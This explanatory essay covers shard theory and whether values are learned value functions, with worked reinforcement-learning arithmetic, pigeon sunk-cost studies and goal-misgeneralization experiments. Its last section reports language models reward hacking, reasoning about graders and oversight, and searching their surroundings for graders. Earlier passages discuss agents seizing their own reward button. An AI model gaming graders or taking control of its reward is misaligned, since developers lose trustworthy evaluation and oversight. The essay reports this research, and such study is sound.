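# Are human values learned value functions or the brain's reward signal?

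## What is the difference between reward, a learned value and a person's values?

Reinforcement learning is learning from consequences. An animal, a person or a computer program does something, receives a signal of how well it went, and adjusts what it does next time. Psychologists began studying this in animals in the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists later turned it into algorithms. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that one of those algorithms describes the firing of certain brain cells rather well. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) is a series of essays on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. It draws on these ideas to claim that what a person cares about lies in circuits that reward has trained, not in the inborn reward signal that trained them.

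At four, a girl spends Saturdays in her grandmother's kitchen because she wants cake. By ten, she loves the kitchen itself and the talk, and she still wants to go after her grandmother gives up baking. In her brain, that love may still be the old response to sugar, with the kitchen only a means of getting it. Or the sugar may have helped build something that now works without it. Comparing these explanations requires a few technical terms.

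### The terms, in one kitchen

The *reward signal* is a single number for how good or bad an outcome is, which a learning system uses to update itself. Most accounts assume that in the brain it comes from innate circuits that respond to things like sugar and pain. This has to be an assumption, as Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, because researchers still dispute how an animal's brain turns a taste or a hug into reward. The brain has to do this by itself, whereas in a video game the designer decides what scores points.

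A *primary reinforcer* triggers the reward signal without training. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists sucrose, water, pain and some social signals as examples. A *secondary reinforcer*, such as money, becomes reinforcing by predicting a primary one. So the cake is a primary reinforcer and the smell of the oven is a secondary one. The grandmother's smile is harder to classify. In the discussion below his essay *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd (2023) notes that many theorists consider social approval innately rewarding, but that he had looked a good deal and knew of no hard evidence for it.

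A *value function* is a learned prediction of the reward still to come from a situation or an action. It adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a slice of cake worth 1 that lies three steps away adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the value of the present situation. An action can therefore have high value even if it brings no reward itself. Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which isn't enjoyable in itself but is a step toward a cup of coffee.

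Niv and Schoenbaum (2008) describe the *reward prediction error* as the gap between what was expected and what is observed. A cake that the girl fully expected produces no error, so she learns nothing from it. A surprise cake produces a positive error, and an expected cake that doesn't arrive produces a negative one.

A *policy* is the learned mapping from situations to actions, such as "at Grandma's, go to the kitchen first". An agent can derive its policy from its value estimates by picking the action with the highest estimate. Some algorithms instead adjust the policy directly and never estimate values, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

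Many learning systems have both a policy, held by an *actor* that selects actions, and value estimates, held by a *critic*. The critic also supplies the prediction error that trains both parts. In the girl's case, the actor sends her down the hall to the kitchen, and the critic computes whether the afternoon is going better or worse than expected.

*Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines someone eating pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person had several thoughts: it'll be fun to see them, the shop is close, time to take out the wallet. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment makes many of those thoughts more likely in similar situations. In the kitchen, the girl may have thought both "Grandma will be glad to see me" and "the cake tin is on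 the low shelf" before she ate the cake. Which thought the reward strengthens could greatly affect what she ends up caring about.

### How a learned value can outlast its reward

The algorithm that caught the neuroscientists' attention is *temporal-difference learning*. The name refers to the difference between successive predictions. Haas gives the example of a forecast for Saturday. On Monday the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday at 60. There is no need to wait for Saturday to find out that Monday's figure was too high, because Tuesday's figure can already correct it. In symbols:

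δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, V is the value estimate, r is the reward received on the way, and δ (delta) is the prediction error. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error is added to the estimate.

Suppose a tone sounds and then juice worth 1 arrives, ending the trial, so V(s′) is 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. On the first trial V(tone) is 0, so the juice is a complete surprise and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The update adds half of that error to V(tone), which becomes 0.5. The table shows the same tone over three trials with juice and three without.

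| Trial | V(tone) before | Juice | Error when juice is due | V(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.438 | 0 | −0.438 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.219 | 0 | −0.219 | 0.109 |

The table leaves out a second error, which occurs when the tone starts. If the tone comes without warning, the moment before it has a value of about 0, so the error equals V(tone). Over the first trials, this error grows while the error at the juice shrinks. Herd describes the same shift in the dopamine response of a mouse that sees a red light three seconds before each food pellet.

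By trial 4 the juice has gone, but the tone starts the trial with a value of 0.875, so an agent that chooses by its value estimates would still work to hear it. The estimate then halves with each trial without juice. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving it would take seven such trials. The estimate also changes only when the tone sounds. By the same rule, a girl who moves abroad at ten and never visits again would keep her estimate of the kitchen unchanged.

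Reward and value are different quantities, and value can guide choices after the reward has stopped. But this doesn't show that the girl loves the kitchen for its own sake. V is defined as a forecast of reward, so every Saturday without cake lowers it. If she still loves the kitchen after years of such Saturdays, then either some other reward (most likely the company) is keeping V high, or her brain is doing something this rule leaves out.

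It certainly does some things the rule leaves out. If the girl hears that her grandmother has sold the house, she revises her plans at once, without first making a disappointing visit. The simple rule can't do this because it is *model-free*, meaning it stores a running estimate but no record of what leads to what. A *model-based* learner has a model of its surroundings and can work out the consequences of the news. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, human learning also draws on working memory and on memories of single events, and researchers can easily mistake the effects of these for reinforcement learning.

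### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" is confusing here because it has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it means a number that estimates the future reward from a situation. In ordinary speech, it can mean a felt desire, such as wanting to go to the kitchen on a Saturday morning. It can also mean something a person endorses on reflection, as when someone says she values honesty.

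A learned value can differ from a person's values, as when an ex-smoker smells a cigarette outside a bar. After years of nicotine, his brain still assigns a high value to smoking, and he feels the craving. If asked what he values, he will talk about his lungs and his children.

If "values" means estimates, the thesis that human values are learned value functions is close to a tautology, and the only thing left to check is whether brains compute such estimates. If it means whatever a person endorses on reflection, the thesis is false as stated, because the ex-smoker has a strong learned estimate that he rejects. The version worth testing is that the motivations that steer people, including those they would endorse, consist of structure that reward has trained.

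Shard theory uses the word "value" in roughly this broad way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, called "shards", that past reinforcement formed and particular contexts activate. By that definition, the craving outside the bar is one of the ex-smoker's values, though "desire" would be closer to normal English.

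Herd goes further and suggests that "values" in humans "might mean almost exactly what it does in RL" (reinforcement learning), with better and more abstract concepts feeding the estimate. A person who values freedom would then have a concept of freedom for which the brain's critic predicts high reward. The small goal of finishing one function in a piece of software would lie on the same continuum. This is an empirical claim and could turn out to be wrong. Herd says that most of the good experimental evidence comes from animals predicting simple rewards over short intervals, and that nobody has direct data on how the system handles abstract ideas.

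### Four claims that can come apart

The statement "values are learned, and reward only trained them" combines four claims. The *storage claim* is that choice is guided by learned structure in the brain, not by the reward signal itself. The *content claim* is that this structure is directed at things in the world, such as juice or friends, and not at reward. The *origin claim* is that values come mainly from reward-driven learning, rather than from the genome or other kinds of learning. The *authority claim* is that the learned values, and not reward, are what the person really values and what others should respect.

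Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. The claim about storage could be true and the claim about content false, because what drives a person could be learned structure that aims at reward. Turner gives the example of a second pizza eater who thinks, before each bite, about how rewarding the pizza will be. Credit assignment strengthens that thought along with the rest, and over time he comes to care about reward itself.

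The claim about a value's content could be true even if the claim about its origin is false. Suppose the girl became attached to her grandmother somewhat as a gosling does to its mother, through an inborn process that fixes on whoever is there at the right age. Her attachment would be about a person in the world, but the cake would have played no part in forming it.

A desire can come from reward-driven learning without having the authority of a person's values. For example, a gambler may have learned from occasional wins to want to play slot machines, but he would pay to be rid of that desire. Few people would tell his family to respect it as what he really values.

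The storage claim also doesn't specify which learned structure is meant. Herd means the critic. Turner says in a note he added in 2023 that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. So "learned value function" fits Herd's version of the thesis better than it fits shard theory, which could still be true if the important structure turned out to be in the actor.

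### The opposing view

The main rival view is that people ultimately seek innate reward and want everything else as a means to it. On this view, the girl loves the kitchen as she loves coins, for what it brings. Haas sets out a similar principle from reinforcement learning, the *reward hypothesis*, which is that we can understand whatever we mean by an agent's goals as maximising the total reward it expects to receive.

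There is a fair amount to be said for the rival. It explains why the tone in the worked example lost its value once it led to nothing, and why people would stop collecting a currency that no shop accepts. Even Turner concedes something here. Offer people pizza with no pleasure in eating it, or the pleasure with no pizza, and he thinks that most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. (He adds that he does not think pleasure and reward prediction error are the same thing, so the concession is smaller than it looks.)

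In its strong form, the rival view holds that people are after reward itself. Turner's test is that a "reward optimizer" reliably picks reward without the pizza over the pizza without reward. Such a person should welcome *wireheading*, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of obtaining what normally causes it. A milder form holds only that learning tends, over time, to produce behaviour that leads to reward, whatever the learner has in mind. This form is compatible with both the storage claim and the content claim. The girl may think of nothing but her grandmother while her learning system goes on adjusting her towards whatever has led to reward. Evidence for the milder form is therefore not enough to establish the strong one.

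### Who holds the thesis, and why alignment researchers care

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner wrote most of the shard theory essays, which began to appear in July 2022. Charles Foster and Logan Smith are also listed as co-authors of the series. Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain circuits involved, published his version the next year. He presents it as consistent with the work of Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, and takes Byrnes's "thought assessors" to do roughly the job of the critic.

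Their interest in human psychology is practical. Developers train AI systems with reward too, and people are the most familiar general intelligence that reward has helped shape. If training on reward produces a mind that wants reward, developers need a reward that is safe to maximise, and they have to worry about the system seizing control of the signal. Turner thinks developers should stop looking for such a reward. He sees reward as a tool for building good habits of thought into a system, so he thinks developers should ask what habits a reward scheme will build. Herd hopes for a more direct way to shape a system's values. If a critic governed what an advanced system pursued, its developers could get it to think about human flourishing and then increase the value the critic attaches to that thought. They would still have to decide what to ask for and find a way to read the system's concepts,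 and he worries that its values might shift once it was out of their control.

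## How could reward shape values without becoming what is valued?

Turner argues that reward changes how a learner thinks and acts, whether or not the learner ever thinks about reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and Pope uses the same image in an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. A chisel shapes a carving, but the carving doesn't have to depict a chisel. The analogy doesn't prove anything about brains, so Pope and Turner need some assumptions about how brains learn before they can make a claim about people.

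### Three assumptions about the brain

The first assumption in their main essay on human values is that the cortex's local wiring starts out mostly random. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning. Genes determine its broad layout, such as which regions connect to which, but they don't build circuits for specific concepts such as juice or grandmothers.

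They also assume that the brain does *self-supervised learning*. It predicts what it is about to sense and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. This requires no teacher or reward. For example, a baby who watches balls roll behind sofas can learn to expect them at the other end.

Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with reward from simple inborn circuits outside the cortex altering the cortex itself.

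In this account, the brain learns concepts through prediction, and reward attaches motivation to them. The random wiring matters mainly for the origin claim, because it leaves little room in the cortex for inborn values. The content claim could be true even without random wiring. If a baby were born liking faces, reward could still teach him to go after juice, and one could still ask whether he cares about the juice or the reward.

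Pope offers two observations that bear on the first assumption. Blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although they lack a large part of the usual sensory input. And people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave, he says, almost exactly like everyone else. Evolution can hardly have prepared for either case, so Pope infers that the learning process reaches ordinary human values from quite varied inputs. That is suggestive, but a blind child still gets fed, hugged and scolded, and his inborn reward circuits presumably work. The same observations would fit a brain with a good deal of inborn social motivation. (Whether genes could even refer to a concept that the cortex has yet to learn is a dispute of its own.)

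### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's running example is a baby who likes juice. At first he doesn't know where juice comes from. He waves his arms, gets hold of a pouch, and some juice ends up in his mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active in his brain just before. At this age, what it strengthens is little more than a reflex to grab a pouch in the middle of his visual field.

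Meanwhile, his predictive learning has been building a rough model of the room, including things he can't currently see. Suppose the pouch is behind him. He happens to turn around and see it, and the old reflex gets him the juice. This time the reward also strengthens turning around when his model of the room has juice somewhere behind him. Unlike the reflex, this new habit can be triggered when he can't see the juice, as long as it is in his model.

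Later he can plan, imagining himself crawling around the sofa to the pouch before he does it. The circuits that used to respond to visible juice now respond to the imagined juice at the end of the plan, and they make him more likely to carry the plan out. By now the influences that grew out of past juice rewards form what Pope and Turner call a juice shard.

Other rewards build other shards. CHAI (the Center for Human-Compatible AI) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person develops a friendship shard.

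Shards can conflict, as when a baby wants both to crawl to the juice and to stay in his father's lap. Pope and Turner describe the choice as a kind of bidding, in which each shard raises the odds of plans that contain what it formed around and may lower the odds of plans that don't. Neuroscientists describe something similar in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain handle behaviors such as tracking prey and fleeing. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest through. This makes bidding a plausible way for a brain to choose, but it offers less support for the rest of the theory, because presumably evolution rather than reward determined what those regions do.

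A shard's influence varies with the situation. In the AXRP interview, Filan brings up people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. This makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one set of influences and thinking about next year activates another, because the second set can lead people to keep Oreos out of sight so that the first isn't activated. Someone with one fixed value for the pleasure of an Oreo and another for fitness would just compare the two, so keeping Oreos out of the house would gain them nothing.

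Pope used to think that a person's shards would eventually reach every compromise that benefited them all, so that the person would pursue a single consistent goal. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because a brain would have to predict all the situations it was going to be in and weight each shard by how often that shard would be active.

### The argument that values are about juice

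None of this yet says what the shard is about. The baby might be pursuing juice, or he might be pursuing reward by way of juice. The argument for the first reading goes roughly like this:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action.
2. Early in learning, those computations represent juice. They don't represent reward.
3. So the computations that grow are directed at juice.
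4. Once they have grown, they steer the learner away from plans that would swap juice for bare reward.

Turner's example of eating pizza with friends illustrates the first two steps. The thoughts before the bite are about a shop and some friends, so when reward strengthens those thoughts, it strengthens an interest in shops and friends.

Turner corrected the first premise in November 2022. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but he came to think this was too narrow, because reward can also create new computations, such as a rule against buying pizza when nearly full. He still thinks learning most easily builds on computations the learner already has. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

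Pope gives an artificial example in which researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle of radius 1. After training, most small changes to the network's settings altered the radius of the whole circle, and few made a bump in the boundary around a single point. Pope guesses that brains learn in a similar way. If they do, one pouch of juice could strengthen something fairly general about juice.

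### The update in numbers

The second premise is the one that decides the matter, and a very small policy-gradient learner is enough to show why. The learner has one decision to make, whether to reach out. The situation has two features, "juice in view" and "this will fire my reward circuit", and each feature x is either on (1) or off (0). Each has a weight w, and the probability of reaching is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

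With both weights at 0, p is 0.5. If the learner reaches and receives reward r, each weight changes by

Δw = α·r·(1 − p)·x

A policy-gradient method raises the log-probability of the action just taken, in proportion to the reward. For this formula, the slope of the log-probability with respect to a weight is (1 − p)·x. Because of the factor (1 − p), the learner changes little after an action it was nearly certain to take. Because of the factor x, the weight on a feature that was off doesn't change, however large the reward.

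Let α and r both be 1. If only "juice in view" is on at the first reach, its weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A second rewarded reach takes it to 0.88. The weight of the reward thought stays at 0 however many times this is repeated. But if both features are on at the first reach, both weights rise to 0.5. The update treats the two features alike, so which weights rise depends on what the learner represented at the time.

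One can run Turner's test on paper by using these weights to score two plans, one that gives juice without reward and one that gives reward without juice. The learner that never thought about reward scores them 0.5 and 0, so it picks juice. The learner that thought about both juice and reward scores each plan 0.5, so the plans tie.

If the thought of reward is present in every trial, the tie breaks in its favor, which counts against Turner's argument. Suppose the thought accompanies a first reach for juice, then one for pizza, then one for cake, and each reach produces a reward of 1. Each food gains weight only from its own trial, while the thought of reward gains weight from all three.

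| Feature | Weight after juice | After pizza | After cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice in view | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pizza in view | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cake in view | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "This will fire my reward circuit" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.17 |

The learner now values bare reward more than any of the foods, which makes it a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition. Turner writes that this could happen when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, because many tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforces its own habits only narrowly. Human childhood involves a very broad range of tasks, so the same could happen in people.

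If the pouches in this example turn out to be empty, r is 0, so Δw is 0 and the juice weight never falls. The learner would keep reaching for empty pouches forever, but only because it has no critic, whose negative prediction errors would lower the weight. This persistence could be mistaken for valuing juice for its own sake.

### Where the argument is open to attack

Critics have questioned the scope of the first premise. Turner wrote about model-free policy gradients, and people are not purely model-free learners. In a learner that plans, reward may mostly train predictions, which the learner then searches to make a choice. Turner expected similar conclusions for many learners that plan. He suspected that the important factor is how much an agent relies on search at the moment of choice.

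Keeping to model-free training may not protect the argument anyway. One critic imagines a machine with two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network trained on it learns to pull left, and if someone secretly swaps the levers it keeps pulling left. That fits Turner's account well. But give a network a memory of its recent rewards, train it by the same method while the levers swap now and then, and it can learn to change levers after a few failures, with no further training. The training rule is the same in both cases, but the second network follows the reward wherever it goes. People obviously remember their rewards too. (Tests in trained networks are the subject of the next section.)

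The objection to the second premise is that people do think about how good something will feel. It is normal to tell a child "You'll love this," for example. Turner grants that intelligent learners will probably come to care about reward to some degree. He expects such values to be weaker than the others, partly because they form after the learner already cares about other things. He also points out that even someone thinking about the pleasure of pizza has to think about the shop to get there, so credit assignment will strengthen some thoughts about the world as well. This argument supports a mixture of values, but it doesn't show that the thoughts about reward will be weak.

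In 2022 Turner also replied briefly to the suggestion that an AI system might think about reward from the start. If a robot puts away trash in a blue room, he argued, nobody worries that it will think "putting trash away leads to blue walls" and so come to care about blue walls. He saw no more reason to expect an AI system to think about reward. He partly withdrew this argument in a note added in 2025. He said he hadn't understood that *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any reward training begins, could supply thoughts about reward early. He now thinks training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

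The concession applies to people better than one might expect. The second premise is very plausible for a baby, who has no concept of enjoyment, let alone of a reward circuit. It is much less plausible for a fifteen-year-old who takes up the guitar after years of hearing which things are fun. The teenager may think "this will be fun", which is a thought about pleasure rather than guitars, though pleasure and the reward signal may not be the same thing.

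Still, training doesn't always use a concept the learner already has. Pope describes language models that contain a good representation of whether one sentence implies another. After further training on that question, they sometimes rely on how many words the two sentences share instead, depending on the training examples. Similarly, a learner with a good concept of reward might become motivated by juice instead, because juice was the easier cue.

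Critics of the third premise say that training favours whatever brings in more reward. "Do what I expect to be rewarded" will bring in more than "get juice" whenever the two lead to different actions, so over time it should become the dominant value. Turner replies that training favours anything that reliably goes along with reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. He adds that the critics' argument would also imply that people mostly want to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for that, when in fact they mostly want other things.

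The reply about red objects holds only if reward and the red object always occur together, and in ordinary life they often don't. Juice is less rewarding to a baby who is full, and not rewarding at all if it has gone off. But this teaches him to want fresh juice when he is thirsty. That desire is more precise, but it is still for something in the world, and he can have it without a concept of reward. The pressure that the critics describe is real, but it can refine desires considerably before it makes anyone want reward itself.

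Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, which seems to guarantee reward-seeking. Turner also challenges this argument, because the proofs assume conditions such as trying every option. If people met those conditions, he says, their learning would eventually lead them to travel across the world to take cocaine. A commenter pointed out that some people do travel for drugs. But most people never try the options that would teach them to want reward more directly.

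### Why a learned value might refuse bare reward

The fourth premise is supposed to explain why so few people want to wirehead. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot eventually works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to keep pressing it instead of picking up trash. A robot that cares about picking up trash therefore leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people refrain from wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can see that they would stop caring about them if they wireheaded.

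The robot needs foresight for this, because a robot that hit the button by accident early on would learn to hit it again. Turner accepts that and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences, just as one would keep cocaine away from a baby.

This makes the fourth premise fit awkwardly with the first. The small learner above can't deliberately refuse anything. Its reward weight is 0, so it is indifferent to bare reward and would accept it half the time if offered nothing else. To refuse because of what would happen to the juice, a learner has to predict consequences and choose by them. The two premises are still compatible, because model-free training can produce a system that plans. But such a system could also plan for reward, which was the critics' point about the levers.

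Turner accepts that some planners would press their own reward button if they had access to it. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward. The question is whether people are anything like AIXI.

Some critics think people pursue predicted reward but calculate it badly. Suppose a man is offered a machine that would give him a lifetime of perfect experiences. On this account, he imagines his family's grief, and the strongly negative prediction attached to that thought outweighs the vaguer pleasures on offer, so he wrongly refuses. If so, people who think more clearly should be more willing to enter.

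Pope imagines brain surgery that would convince a person that everything in the world was going well. The learned circuits that evaluate how things are going would then constantly produce their highest scores, but almost nobody wants the operation. He concludes that such a score serves to shape behaviour, and that raising it isn't what people value.

The two sides may be closer than they look, because a planner can use a score in two ways. It can pick the plan that scores best now, or it can pick the plan that will lead to the highest scores later. Someone who scores the surgery now, with his present concern for his family, finds that it scores terribly. Someone who is after high scores later should book the operation. The refusals fit the first kind of planner, and for that planner the content claim can be true even though every choice goes through a prediction of reward. (Herd's version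 of the thesis, in which the critic holds a person's values, depends on something like this.)

Refusals alone can't settle the dispute, since a person may also refuse out of fear of surgeons. Some people do choose something close to bare reward. Turner says the strongest remaining evidence against his view is that some people value reward strongly and many seem to value it a little.

### Does shard theory predict anything?

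Pope and Turner also support the theory by using it to explain known facts about human psychology, which is sometimes called retrodiction. One example concerns a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to people having been rewarded for helping children mostly face to face, so the learned influence is stronger when a child is in view than when a charity's letter describes one.

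The theory could have explained the opposite finding just as easily. If people gave as readily to distant children as to nearby ones, the explanation could be that reward had strengthened a general concept of a child in need, just as a fright from a bear teaches someone to run from large furry animals. The theory can't predict either result because it has no rule for how widely a given reward generalises.

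The interview shows the same looseness. Pope suggests that abstract reflection seldom decides what people eat. Filan replies that he is a vegan and turns down meat on menus for that reason. Pope calls this pretty unusual, then tentatively proposes that people have a learned preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can extend moral concern to animals. He may be right, but he is adding a new shard to explain a new fact. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review of the theory against psychology and neuroscience, makes a related criticism, arguing that the emphasis on context resembles conditioning and that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. Filan's veganism looks like such an influence, since one general principle changes what he orders from every menu.

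Another retrodiction is the *sunk cost fallacy*, which is sticking with a losing course because of what one has already put into it. On a shard account, finishing what one started has usually led to reward, so reward has strengthened persistence, which continues even when it doesn't help. The main rival explanation is that adults learn a cultural rule against waste and apply it too widely. If so, animals shouldn't commit the fallacy.

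Pigeons seem to commit the sunk cost fallacy. Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost*, had eight pigeons start on a task that took 30 pecks. Partway through, each bird could finish the task or switch to a key that always took 15 pecks. When the original task also had 15 pecks left, the birds stayed with it 70.6 per cent of the time. When it had 20 left, they should always have switched, but they still stayed in 43.8 per cent of trials.

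That counts against the cultural explanation, but it doesn't show that past reward is responsible. Pope and Turner cite a pigeon result that goes against their explanation, and the evidence on reward history is mixed across the experiments.

Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, used a task in which half the trials gave food after 10 pecks and the others took 40, 80 or 160. A bird that always persisted would need 45 pecks per meal on average, while one that gave up after 10 and started a new trial would need 21. All four pigeons had previously persisted on this task. The researchers then gave them a version in which giving up was much better, and afterwards the birds gave up consistently, even when they returned to the original task.

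*Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* reports a change in the other direction. In one experiment, pigeons learned that pecking the colour linked to the more laborious key gave them longer access to food. They then committed the fallacy by coming to prefer that key. An earlier version of the training with half the feeding time had failed, but the researchers also cut the number of pecks between versions, so the longer feeding may not fully explain the change in results. Another team had tried to induce persistence with a particular history of reward, but its pigeons persisted less than birds without that history.

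Persistence may also have little to do with past rewards for finishing. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest that it may simply be the default when a pigeon can't easily tell that it is time to quit. When they added signals marking the transitions between peck requirements, the birds made the error less often, and some started quitting too early.

Even the favourable results support only the general idea that past reward shapes persistence. An ordinary value function would produce the same behaviour, because a pigeon that had done well by persisting would assign persistence a high value. The results also don't test the content claim, since the pecking doesn't show whether the bird is after grain or reward. A prediction about context would be a riskier test of shard theory. For example, a trader whose job has taught her to sell losing shares quickly should do so at work, but still sit through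 a bad film because she paid for the ticket. If she walks out of the film as well, a general rule about losses explains her behaviour better than a shard formed at work.

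## Do artificial agents trained by reward come to pursue reward?

Artificial agents are a useful test of the content claim, which holds that learned motivations aim at things in the world and not at reward. They allow experiments that are impossible with a child, whose reward signal nobody can read directly and whose brain nobody can rewire to find out what he was after. Researchers write an artificial agent's reward function, so they know exactly what reward it received and when. After training, they can move whatever used to bring reward and watch where the agent goes, and they can inspect and alter its network.

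### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places and let the agents play without further training. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

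An agent that runs right will reach many coins by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This fits the earlier point that the pressure towards reward can refine a learned goal without making reward the goal. But the pressure isn't always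 strong. Agents that had to find cheese in the top right region of a maze kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

The agent also affects which correlate of reward it learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Another agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, as if they were valuable in themselves, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

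The CoinRun agents had both an actor and a critic, so the researchers could check whether the two had learned the same thing. The critic assigned high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent guided by its critic should have stopped at the wall, where the estimated value was highest, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The designers had rewarded getting the coin, but the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to go right. Because the actor and critic can differ in this way, it matters which learned structure the storage claim refers to.

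### The cheese inside the network

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a network represents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco's team had trained in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In the agent's training mazes, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

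The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of decision, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This resembles the context-dependent motivation that shard theory predicts, as when a person wants an Oreo more because it is in plain view.

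About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether those channels affected the network's choice, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. When they raised one activation out of 32,768, the network often headed for the spot which that activation represented. They couldn't send it to every spot this way, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other cheese-tracking circuits that they hadn't found.

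This is about as direct as evidence for the content claim gets. Reward trained the network, and the part that steers it represents cheese.

But this was an easy test of the content claim. The agents saw only the game's pixels and had no memory of earlier rewards. Like the small learner, they had no thought of reward for training to strengthen, so they couldn't have come to pursue reward as such even if Turner's argument is wrong. The experiments show that reward can train a system to pursue something other than reward, but not that this would happen in a system able to think about reward.

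"Go right" also isn't a value in the human sense, because the agent can't reflect on it or defend it. The researchers also stopped the learning before they moved the coin, whereas a person's attachment to a friend has to survive while the brain keeps learning. If training had continued, the missing rewards would have begun to change the agent, as the random coins did.

### Language models that reason about their graders

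Language models are a harder test, because they learn about reward from text before any reward training starts. In later training, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores their answers, for instance by running tests on the code they write. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the developers didn't intend. It is common enough that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest detected cheating rate for a public model as recently as June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (The comparison covers models that METR tested with the same software set-up.)

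Models' written reasoning also mentions being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in the OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a period of capability training before any safety training. Over this period, reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario increased in both alignment and capability tests. Explicit reasoning about reward also increased, and the model searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Longer reasoning didn't explain the rise, since the rise also appeared in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

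However, a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what drives it. In one task, reasoning about reward increased, but the rate of misbehaviour ended roughly where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that they couldn't determine the reason for a bad action directly from what the model wrote.

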